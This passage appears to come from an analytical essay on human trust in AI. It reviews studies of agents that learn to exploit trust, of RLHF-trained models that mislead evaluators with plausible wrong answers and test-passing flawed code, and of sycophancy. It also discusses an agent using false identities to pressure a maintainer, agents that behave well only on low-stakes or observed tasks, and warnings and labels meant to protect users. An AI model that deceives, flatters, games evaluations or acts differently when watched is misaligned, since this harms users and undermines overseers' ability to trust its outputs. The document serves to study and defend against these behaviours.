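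In such a case the attacker is mainly to blame, and the company behind the agent shares the blame if it left the agent easy to compromise. Users can protect themselves to some extent, but less than they may think. One participant checked the agent's first few results and trusted the rest if those matched, which could miss errors in the later results. The hospital pharmacist's Friday check could also miss tampering. If an attacker had altered only the assistant's answers about one brand of painkiller, all twenty answers the pharmacist checked could be correct.

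## Can a system learn to manipulate trust without being told to?

The pharmacist's Friday check could fail even if nobody had tampered with the assistant. Suppose the assistant answered well when little was at stake and badly when someone's health depended on it. Twenty easy questions would not reveal this. A good record is evidence that an agent is good only if a bad agent would probably have done worse. A bad agent that can choose when to behave well may do no worse until the stakes are high.

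### What a run of successes proves

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. A user starts at even odds on whether an agent is good or bad. She assumes that a good agent succeeds at 95% of its tasks and a bad one at 50%. The agent then succeeds five times in a row. Each success is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 times as likely from a good agent as from a bad one, so her confidence that the agent is good rises to

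0.95⁵ / (0.95⁵ + 0.5⁵) ≈ 96%

But suppose all five tasks were small, and a bad agent also succeeds at 95% of small tasks. Both kinds of agent are then equally likely to succeed, so her confidence should still be 50%. The table shows what her confidence should be for different kinds of bad agent.

| Bad agent's success rate on small tasks | Confidence after 5 successes | Confidence after 20 successes |
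| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 57% | 75% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

A longer record helps in every row except the last. If the user now gives the agent a large task, which a bad agent always fails, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48%. Under her original assumptions, she would estimate it at 93%.

Taddeo's ratio of successes to attempts would give this agent a perfect score in every row. This problem is worse than the one Jill has with Jack. His moods might change tomorrow, but they don't depend on how much she has at stake.

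A swindler could program an agent to behave like this. Several researchers have shown that a similar pattern can also arise when a program learns to maximise a score, without anyone describing the tactic to it.

### A trustee that repaid and then stopped

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a program to play a trust game against people. In each of the game's ten rounds, a human investor receives 20 units and decides how many to send to the program, which plays the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the program returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum.

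To model how investors behave, the researchers first recorded 232 people playing with random repayments and trained a small neural network to predict their choices. People generally invested more after a generous repayment. The researchers then let the trustee program practise against this network, because it needed far more games than they could have run with real people. Its objective was to keep as many units as possible over the ten rounds, with no reference to trust.

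The program learned to start with high repayments and then cut them sharply. If an investor sent only 4 units in an early round, it might return 75% of the 12 that resulted, leaving her with 25 units instead of the 20 she would have had by sending nothing. If this persuaded her to send all 20 in a later round and the program returned nothing, it would keep 60. It always returned nothing in the last round, when her trust could no longer lead to further investments.

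Against 209 real people, this trustee earned significantly more than one that repaid at random. The stakes were small, at one cent per unit, and the program did slightly worse against people than against the network. Even so, it had learned to exploit people's reasonable habit of trusting a partner who had repaid them.

In another experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, even a complete and fair-looking set of rewards misled people. The 157 participants repeatedly chose between two squares, and a program decided beforehand which square would pay out on each trial. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but its objective was to make people prefer one of them. It mostly placed that square's rewards on trials when people were likely to choose it, and the other square's rewards on trials when they weren't. This let it control which rewards people saw. They judged the squares by those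 rewards and chose the favoured one 70% of the time.

### A robot that carried fewer plates

The trustee program won trust in order to exploit it, whereas the robot in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) exploits trust a person already has. The paper defines a trusting person as someone who doesn't know the robot's objective and learns about it by watching it act, assuming that the robot isn't trying to influence her.

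In their main example, a robot and a person set a table in two turns. Each can carry up to two plates per turn, though not both at the same time. Every plate on the table earns each of them one point, but for carrying *u* plates in a turn, the robot loses 0.2*u*² points and the person loses 0.25*u*². By carrying a second plate, the robot therefore loses another 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points but earns one, so a robot that wasn't trying to influence the person would carry two.

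The robot can do better by carrying one plate. A trusting person will reason that it stops at one only if carrying is hard for it, which in this game means a difficulty figure of at least 1/3. If she at first thought any figure from 0 to 1.5 was equally likely, her estimate becomes 2/3, more than three times the true figure of 0.2. She then carries two plates herself.

| How the robot models the person | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's score | Person's score |
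| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She already knows its objective | 2, then 2 | Nothing | 2.4 | 4 |
| She is trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| She is fully rational and knows that carrying is probably easy for robots | 2, then 2 | Nothing | 2.4 | 4 |
| She is fully rational but knows little about robots | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

When the robot misleads a trusting person, it gains 0.4 points, she loses 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four. The last two rows show that being aware of the robot's motives isn't enough to protect her. A rational person knows the robot may be trying to influence her, but if she has little other information about it, she still ends up carrying the plates.

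Misleading a person doesn't always harm her. When Losey and Sadigh simulated a robot and a person pushing a table towards a goal, the robot began by pushing it the wrong way, which convinced the person to take over. Both did better than when the robot pushed towards the goal throughout. Losey and Sadigh also see a benign use in rehabilitation, where robots can do too much of the work for patients.

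The researchers then tested such a tactic on ten volunteers, who worked with a virtual robot to keep a simulated pendulum upright. The robot sometimes unbalanced the pendulum so that the volunteers would do more. They did, although the pendulum was upright less of the time. On a seven-point scale, they rated the idea that the robot was trying to keep the pendulum upright at only 3.45, compared with 5.60 for a robot that always helped. Both robots in fact had this goal, yet the volunteers didn't report understanding the misleading robot significantly less well. Because the researchers set the tactic by hand, the study is evidence that the tactic can mislead people, but not that a robot can arrive at it by maximising its score. The evidence for that comes from the calculations.

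### A robot that lowered trust

A system can also manipulate trust by reducing it. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that helps a person search 15 sites for threats. At each site the robot goes in first and then advises her whether to wear heavy protective gear. Its objective is to finish quickly while keeping her from harm, and does not include her trust.

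The robot does have a model of her trust, however, which is a number between 0 and 1:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each piece of good advice adds 10 to α and each piece of bad advice adds 20 to β, because failures affect people's trust in machines more than successes do. If α is 50 and β is 100, trust starts at 0.33. One piece of good advice raises it to 0.38, and one piece of bad advice lowers it to 0.29.

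The person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to her trust. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what she does the rest of the time. In the "disuse" model she ignores the robot and decides for herself. In the "reverse psychology" model she does the opposite of what it recommends.

A robot that assumes reverse psychology, meaning that people do the opposite of advice they distrust, can control a person who distrusts it almost as well as it can control one who trusts it. If her trust is 0.1, she will do the opposite of what it says 90% of the time, so the robot should recommend leaving the gear off when it wants her to wear it. This advice is also wrong, which lowers her trust further and makes her more predictable. Average trust fell from 0.33 to between 0.22 and 0.24. A robot that assumed disuse, meaning that people ignore advice they distrust, gave honest advice,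 and trust rose to between 0.45 and 0.48.

Guo and colleagues found that a bonus for advice that gained trust mostly corrected this behaviour. The bonus was worth about 30 points at the first site but less than 0.05 at the last, where the robot could still give reversed advice. It also made the mission go worse when trust started low. Such a bonus, like Chen's proposed reward for responding to trust, is only as good as its measure of trustworthy conduct. Guo and colleagues avoided the worst problem by giving the bonus when the robot was right about the threat, rather than when it seemed helpful.

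The results come only from simulations, so they are not evidence that people working with robots do the opposite of what a distrusted robot advises. When the simulated person merely ignored advice she distrusted, a robot that expected her to do the opposite performed worse than one with the correct model of her. A robot may therefore manipulate people because its model of them is wrong, and gain nothing from doing so.

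In all this work, the researchers gave the program a model of how people respond and a score that depended on those responses. They didn't need to tell it to mislead anyone. But a chat assistant usually has no separate model of its users' trust, so these results don't show that ordinary training would make an assistant mislead people.

### When training rewards seeming right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a common way to train chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that look right, the training rewards the model for making its answers look right, even when they are wrong.

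Wen and colleagues compared language models before and after this kind of training. One model answered questions about long passages and gave arguments for its answers. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Another model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to assess each one.

After training, the models gave answers that people approved more often but that were hardly more accurate. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

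| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted approval of answers and arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the earlier experiment, researchers instructed a model to argue persuasively for wrong answers about biology and law. The models here were given no such instruction, but they still became better at inventing plausible evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests that people usually thought of. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full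 set but typically failed the evaluators' first test.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't making less effort. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness instead of approval. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people much less often. This is good evidence that rewarding approval caused the problem.

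The models were small and are now old. The passages were around 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and few people can read that much in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely partly on the model's own argument. In the programming experiment, two simple tests replaced human approval. They were a fair substitute, since their results correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). It is uncertain how far the effect extends to newer models or to evaluators with more time, but many customers of a pharmacy's assistant have even less time and expertise than these evaluators.

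### Sycophancy and trust

People tend to approve of answers that take their side, so training on approval might produce sycophancy too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models affirmed what users said they had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed these actions 49% more often than people did.

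One set of 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only cases where the community had said yes, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Reddit's verdicts aren't always right, but they are unlikely to have been wrong half the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, including a plan to forge a former supervisor's signature.

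Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either sided with them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

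They trusted the sycophantic chatbot more as well. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives these differences for the live conversations:

| What participants rated | Sycophantic chatbot compared with the other |
| --- | --- |
| Trust in its performance | 8% higher |
| Moral trust | 9% higher |
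| Quality of its responses | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

"Moral trust" combines ratings of six of the chatbot's qualities, including integrity and goodwill. Baier thought trust relied on goodwill, so some participants may have trusted the chatbot in the sense that Ryan says is a mistake. But they may have got the idea that it has goodwill from the questionnaire, as can happen with questions about machine consciousness.

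The comparison probably exaggerates how much sycophancy raises trust. The researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it was not a neutral adviser. Some of the difference in trust may arise because people disliked a chatbot that condemned them. Comparing both with a chatbot that weighed each case on its merits would show how much trust the flattery added.

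The word "dependence" in the title is also stronger than the evidence. Participants said they would be more likely to use the chatbot again, but nobody checked whether they did. The four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots is better evidence of how reliance develops, though it varied a chatbot's warmth rather than its readiness to agree.

Cheng and colleagues warn of a loop in which users rate sycophantic answers highly, developers train models on those ratings, and the resulting models win more trust and more use. Their experiments support the idea that users prefer such answers. They don't show that training on ratings made the 11 models sycophantic, because the researchers used instructions rather than training to make their chatbot sycophantic. Wen and colleagues' results make it plausible that training had this effect, but the models might also be agreeable because their developers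 asked for a supportive tone.

If the loop does exist, it could affect an assistant that the pharmacy trained on customers' ratings, even if the pharmacy's only aim was to make it more helpful. If a customer says that she has been doubling her dose on bad days and that it seems to work, the assistant might tell her that she knows her own body best. She would probably rate this answer well and trust the assistant more.

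### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

Jacovi and colleagues, who think automated systems have no real intent, would look for a person who meant to mislead her. They would find nobody in this case, but they would find someone behind the trustee program, because Dezfouli and colleagues set out to build an adversary, even though they left the program to discover the tactic itself. Guo and colleagues wanted the robot to keep a person safe, and they often put "manipulate" in quotation marks when describing what it did.

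A less strict view is that the designer must choose where to steer people but need not choose the means. *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* uses "computational manipulation" to mean manipulation that an AI drives, and begins its account with nudges. A nudge changes how people encounter their options without removing any, as when a cafeteria owner puts the salad in front of the dessert. The designer has decided in advance which choice to make more likely. This fits the experiment with the two squares, where the researchers picked the favoured square beforehand, but not the models in Wen and colleagues' study, whose developers had no preference about which wrong answers people believed.

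There is a good reason to define manipulation as intentional. People resent manipulators for meaning to use them, and if nobody meant to use them, it is hard to say whom they should resent.

But some orchids attract male wasps by looking and smelling like females, and biologists call this deception although no orchid planned it. The resemblance evolved because it fooled wasps. Similarly, a model might give misleading answers because similar answers fooled evaluators during training. Wen and colleagues' control supports this explanation, since the models they trained on true correctness misled people less. This suggests a more precise version of the definition that separated a trained flatterer from a tidy web page: an influence is manipulation if it misleads or bypasses people's judgement and exists *because* it does so.

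Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a fair version of the trustee, which shows why the definition needs to mention misleading people. This program was trained to make the investor's and trustee's total earnings as equal as possible. Like the first program, it made generous repayments early on when investments were low, to encourage people to invest more. But it then shared the proceeds, so investors who expected this were right. Both programs steered people by repaying them, but only the first misled them about what it would do.

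Much of this dispute is about what the word "manipulation" is for. Someone who wants to blame a manipulator has to identify a person who intended the harm or carelessly allowed it. But to decide whether a chatbot is safe to use, we need to know how it influences people, whatever its makers had in mind, and we can learn that without settling whether software can have intentions.

### Telling a strategy from a by-product

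Even without intentions, a system may mislead people through a strategy that adjusts to the person and the goal, or through a habit that is a by-product of training and persists whether or not it helps. The difference would matter to a pharmacy using such a system, because enough ordinary tests would probably reveal a habit, but a strategy might appear only when it worked.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. Using false identities looks more strategic than flattery, because they are of little use unless somebody believes them. But a language model could also produce them by imitating human behaviour in its training text, so the conduct alone doesn't show whether the agent was acting strategically.

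Researchers would get better evidence by changing one thing at a time, such as what the person can check. Suppose two customers ask the pharmacy's assistant the same question, and one mentions that she has the leaflet in front of her. If the assistant invents references only for the customer who didn't mention a leaflet, it is adjusting to how likely it is to be caught. Losey and Sadigh's robot adjusts in this way, carrying one plate for a trusting person and two for a rational person who is well informed.

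Researchers could also change what the system gains. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two trustees on the same data about people but gave them different objectives, and only the one that maximised its own earnings took advantage of investors. To test a chatbot that is already trained, researchers could tell it that the pharmacy earns more from one painkiller and see whether its medical claims about that painkiller change.

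A third option is to change how long the relationship will last. A flattering habit should be much the same in the first conversation and the last, while an agent that builds trust for later use has no reason to keep building it at the end. The trustee's refusal to repay in round ten fits the behavior of such an agent. But the program received the round number as an input, so training could have left it with a fixed rule to repay nothing in round ten. Guo and colleagues' robot, by contrast, calculated the consequences of its advice at every site.

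The difference matters because a system that calculates can find new tactics for new people, whereas a learned rule may fail outside the conditions that produced it. Dezfouli and colleagues found such failures in the task with the two squares. A program trained against the network that imitated people steered that network to the target square 76% of the time. A program trained against a simple learning algorithm steered the same network there only 58% of the time, when chance would have given 50%.

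Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it represents its answer as false. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. On their own programming model, the detector did little better than chance. We would expect this if the model did not represent its code as wrong and had only learned to write code that people accept. But the detector may have missed a representation that was there, so the result is only weak evidence for that explanation.

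When a system influences people through rewards, investigators can examine the rewards instead. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose an audit to detect whether a schedule of rewards is covertly steering people. They replace the opaque networks used to imitate human choices with interpretable ones with only four internal units. Such an audit could reveal steering without access to the system's reasoning, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had intended it.

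No published test has established which kind of sycophancy the models in Cheng and colleagues' study have. The models affirmed people in all sorts of situations, which looks more like a habit. To find out, researchers would have to check whether a model flatters some users more than others, and whether it stops when flattery no longer earns approval. The test would also have to look like ordinary use, because a model that recognised it might behave well until it ended, just as the bad agent in the invented example succeeded at small tasks.

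## Do warnings, labels and checking protect people?

A customer can't run tests like these on the pharmacy's assistant, but somebody could warn her about it. A good warning would make her trust the assistant less when it is wrong or working against her, without making her ignore good advice. Most experiments have tested warnings only with chatbots that were trying to mislead or persuade people, so they provide little evidence about how warnings affect trust in good advice.

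### Reminding people that it is a machine

Masotti discusses the philosopher Henry Shevlin's proposal for a law that would make developers constantly remind users that they are not dealing with a mind. Masotti calls such reminders authenticity alerts. His sample alert tells users that their digital companion cannot feel anything and that its expressions are no reason to trust it.

He doubts that alerts would work reliably, because the studies of politeness to computers suggest people respond socially to machines even when they know the machines have no feelings. He also quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle. In 2001, she and her colleagues introduced thirty children to Cog, a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cog's main developer, Brian Scassellati, showed each child how it tracked eye movements, followed people's motion and imitated what they did. After half an hour, Cog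 seemed to be a long list of instructions scrolling down a screen, but within minutes the children were again treating it as a creature and playmate and competing for its attention.

Masotti accepts that adults may behave differently. The story is also more about play than trust. A child can want a robot's attention without expecting it to keep a promise, just as she might hold a tea party for a doll. Masotti concedes that alerts might reduce misplaced trust somewhat, but he notes that if people need to anthropomorphise a companion to benefit from it, an effective alert would defeat the companion's purpose.

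An experiment suggests a simpler reason why reminders may fail, which is that people already know what the reminders tell them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Participants all used the same chatbot but saw different notices.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
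| --- | --- |
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A card and a banner labelling the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made practically no difference. The researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, and the label didn't make the chatbot seem noticeably colder or more manipulative. Of the people who were shown the label, 98% remembered it afterwards. But at least 98% of every group, including the group with no label, knew they had been talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of the group with no label falsely remembered seeing one.

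Unlike this label, Masotti's alert also warns people what not to infer from a display of emotion. The chatbot in the experiment argued mainly with facts, so testing his alert would require a chatbot that displays compassion, like FriendGPT.

### Matching displayed emotion to behaviour

Masotti also considers changing the machine instead of the user's beliefs. Developers would design an agent so that the emotions it displays always match how it will behave, and its owner would guarantee this. FriendGPT could keep looking concerned, provided it kept supporting Alan. Alan would then be right to rely on it, though anyone who thinks trust requires a motive would still call his trust misplaced.

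A developer might give an agent a formal, restrained manner to avoid promising more than it can do, but for cultural reasons Japanese users might take that manner as a sign of reliability. Another difficulty is that the owner could still alter the agent or shut it down. Masotti concludes that developers must either make AI trustworthy or stop it from eliciting trust.

The law could reduce the second difficulty by requiring a company to give users notice and help them find other support before it closes a service. Displays that have no matching behaviour are a harder problem. Alan can check whether FriendGPT keeps its promise to be there when he needs it. But when it says that his troubles hurt it, it is claiming a feeling, and no amount of support would make that claim true. Developers could remove such claims and leave in the promises that the company can keep.

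### What the law requires chatbots to disclose

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to require labels. Since 2 August 2026, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI. The Act makes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, has applied since January 2026. It requires operators to give clear notice that a companion is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell the user that they are talking to AI. By default, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

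The reminders for minors are similar to authenticity alerts, and Turkle's story is most discouraging about that age group. The reminders may still help, because a child who goes on treating the chatbot as a friend might at least take a break from it.

For adults, both laws address the problem of mistaking an AI for a human. People in the experiment by Gressel and colleagues made this mistake, believing they were texting a new friend in Mumbai or Delhi. A label would have ended that deception, but a criminal syndicate won't add one. The companies most likely to comply are those whose customers already know they are using a chatbot, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that a label won't make those customers much more careful.

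Labels can also lower trust for reasons unrelated to quality. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust whether or not people already suspected it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that people also lost trust in the people and organisations that made the disclosure. It also describes a study in which people preferred answers written by AI until they learned who had written them. The answers were no worse than before, so this change was not calibration. If the pharmacy labelled a leaflet as AI-written and a rival gave out the same leaflet without a label, customers might trust the rival more. This gives honest businesses a reason not to disclose their use of AI unless the law requires their competitors to disclose it too.

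### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

The notice that worked in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment told people something they didn't know by quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its goal. It cut the shift in opinion by about half. People also rated the conversation as more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Schneier would probably welcome that reaction, since it is directed at the organisation as well as the machine.

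The notice was also unusually candid. A campaign that tells its chatbot to hide its goal is unlikely to publish that instruction voluntarily, and could publish a false one instead. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They point to the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsors but doesn't cover chatbots.

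A more general warning may also help, and it doesn't depend on the campaign's honesty. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that tried to change their views. Some first read that language models can sound confident, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The warnings reduced the change in people's views by about 48%. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side their chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference.

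The effect looks smaller in absolute terms, at about two points on a 100-point scale, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. But general trust in AI did not fall significantly, so the warning seems to have made people wary of persuasion without making them distrust AI in general.

The warning may also have made people resist good arguments. Every chatbot in both experiments was trying to persuade, and Orchinik and Rand say researchers still need to find out how to reduce manipulation while keeping the benefits of accurate AI. The political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides. A warning doesn't protect someone if it stops a good argument from changing her mind about new housing.

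### Flagging manipulation during a conversation

A warning at the start of a conversation can't tell people which replies to doubt. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) present DISARM, an interface they built to flag manipulative tactics during the conversation. They tested it on 488 Americans who asked an AI agent for advice.

Participants first rated how far they believed eight statements. They then chose a topic from those where their belief and confidence were low. The agent had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful goal related to that topic. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions. Each participant sent the agent between seven and ten messages, and 238 participants did so with DISARM switched on.

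After the agent's third reply, DISARM interrupted with a notice that the agent could be manipulative. The notice also identified the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). A short tutorial followed. From then on, every manipulative reply had a small tag. Participants could click to see the suspect phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might be influencing them and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary showed how much of the conversation had been manipulative.

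| What the researchers measured | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift towards the belief the agent was promoting (0–100 scale) | 15.30 | 3.30 |
| Trust that the agent had good intentions (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Agent is ethical (1–7) | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| Agent is capable (1–7) | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| Advice is biased (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Plans to act on some of the advice (1–7) | 4.24 | 3.23 |

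People with DISARM moved 78% less towards the agent's goal. They also had much less trust in its good intentions (d = −0.84). But even after repeated notices that the agent was manipulating them, they rated its intentions, on average, only half a point below the middle of the scale. The other group's average was 5.02. Here too, the questionnaire may have given people the idea that a chatbot has intentions.

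DISARM changed what people believed more than how they talked. About 40% of the messages they sent showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the agent's motives. Talking to the manipulative agent also made both groups about 11 points more confident in their beliefs, whether or not they knew what it was doing.

The main limitation is that DISARM took its flags from the agent's own plan, which set out the tactic before each reply, so it didn't have to detect anything. When Smith and colleagues asked a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with two human judges was barely better than chance (κ between 0.01 and 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judges agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49). The experiment is good evidence of what accurate flags could do, but nobody yet knows how to produce them for an ordinary chatbot.

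Inaccurate flags could do a lot of harm. Suppose one conversation in 100 is manipulative, and a detector flags 90% of manipulative conversations and 5% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495. About 85% of its warnings would be false, even though it is far better than the detector Smith and colleagues tried. Their study had no group that talked to an honest agent, so it is unclear how people would react to a false flag.

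### Calibration or collateral damage

Smith and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted AI assistants in general, before the study and near its end. This trust fell in both groups. Every change in the table except the marked one was statistically significant.

| Statement about AI assistants in general (1–7) | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 to 5.04 | 5.22 to 4.84 |
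| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 to 4.54 (not significant) | 4.61 to 4.18 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 to 4.52 | 4.83 to 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 to 2.99 | 3.47 to 3.07 |

The second set of answers came after the researchers had told everyone about the agent's manipulation and its hidden aim. The results therefore show what happens when people find out that a chatbot has manipulated them, but they can't isolate DISARM's own effect on general trust. Orchinik and Rand asked about trust straight after the conversation, when most of their participants had not just learned of any manipulation. This may be why they found no significant fall in trust.

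The fall looks like an unwarranted side effect, because the participants had learned little about other assistants. Researchers had told one agent to deceive them, which did not make the assistants they use at work any less honest.

But participants also learned that a chatbot can seem ordinary while pursuing a hidden aim, and those without DISARM had just experienced this without a warning. People who hadn't realised it was possible had good reason to become less willing to act on advice without checking it, so a fall of 0.3 or 0.4 points on that question seems reasonable. The fall in ratings of competence is harder to defend, since the agent gave bad advice because it was instructed to, not because it lacked ability.

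Only the belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell significantly further with DISARM. Ryan would call any fall in this belief a correction, because he thinks no machine has anyone's interests at heart. Manzini and colleagues assess each assistant and its developer, so they would consider the fall justified only for assistants that are misaligned with their users.

These falls were all small, and nobody measured whether they lasted. A better test would give people a new assistant a week later, honest for half and manipulative for the rest. If the earlier experience had improved their judgement, they would trust the manipulative assistant less than newcomers would, and the honest one about as much. If they trusted both less, the experience would only have made them more suspicious.

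### Showing how sure the system is

Dorsch and Deroy proposed giving people a number for how reliable each output is. This should do better than a general warning, since an accurate number would be low when the system was likely to be wrong. But people have to understand the number. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they interpreted "confidence" in conflicting ways. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One said that if a chatbot was very confident, it must already have checked, so she wouldn't need to.

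The researchers then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and most people saw some sign of high or low confidence with it. Those people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. These labels therefore affected ratings about as little as correctness did. Because the researchers paired labels and answers at random, the labels were as likely to mislead people as to help them.

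These indicators had only a small effect on trust before people learned whether the answer was correct. That is worrying, because it is when the customer has to decide whether to take the tablet. Warren and colleagues emphasise that the indicators stopped affecting trust afterwards, but this matters less, because nobody needs an estimate of whether an answer is right once they know.

More detailed displays can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups each saw the answers with one addition: a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words the model was less sure of.

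Shading the words increased how often people agreed with the AI, from 67% to 73%. The diagram made people less likely to check. They clicked on a link for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without scores. Another analysis in the paper gives lower click rates for the diagram group, so the size of the drop in clicks is uncertain. None of the displays made people's answers more accurate.

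Perhaps the diagram looked like a check that someone had already done. The scores may also have been poor, because language models are often overconfident when wrong, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select for good scores. Better scores might help more. Making people check may work better than giving them a reason to, since Liao and Sundar's verification button lowered trust in a false health claim even among people who had to click it.

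### Finding out whether the advice was right

People might also learn from experience which assistants to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much people relied on the assistant after those four.

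In some experiments, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In others they didn't. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded them.

| | Assistant with a record of being right | Assistant with a record of being wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

People who were not shown the correct answers did not learn to discount an assistant that had been wrong every time. This is partly because the researchers chose difficult questions. In an earlier check, people got only 47% of them right, about what they would have got by guessing, and someone who can't tell whether an answer is right can't use it to judge the assistant. Four conversations also gave people little time to learn, though many people ask a pharmacy's assistant fewer than four questions a year.

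Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In a later experiment where people did learn the answers, they followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones.

The hospital pharmacist gets this kind of feedback every Friday, but the woman gets almost none. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure without causing any symptoms, so she might take it for weeks and conclude that the assistant was right. Jones and colleagues note that timely feedback may be unavailable in many fields. The pharmacy could provide some by having a pharmacist review a sample of the assistant's answers each day and contact any customer who received a wrong one.

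## What depends on whether trust in machines makes sense

A pharmacy can review its assistant's answers, and contact customers who received a wrong one, without deciding whether those customers trusted the assistant or only relied on it. It is therefore fair to ask whether the dispute over trust in machines makes any practical difference. One argument that it does starts from the danger of undeserved trust:

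1. Artificial agents can raise people's trust without being any more trustworthy.
2. To call the resulting trust misplaced, we need a standard for well-placed trust.
3. If people cannot trust machines, the standard is that no trust in a machine is well placed.
4. If people can trust machines, the standard has to tell us when they do so rightly.
5. So design rules, blame and remedies should differ depending on whether people can trust machines.

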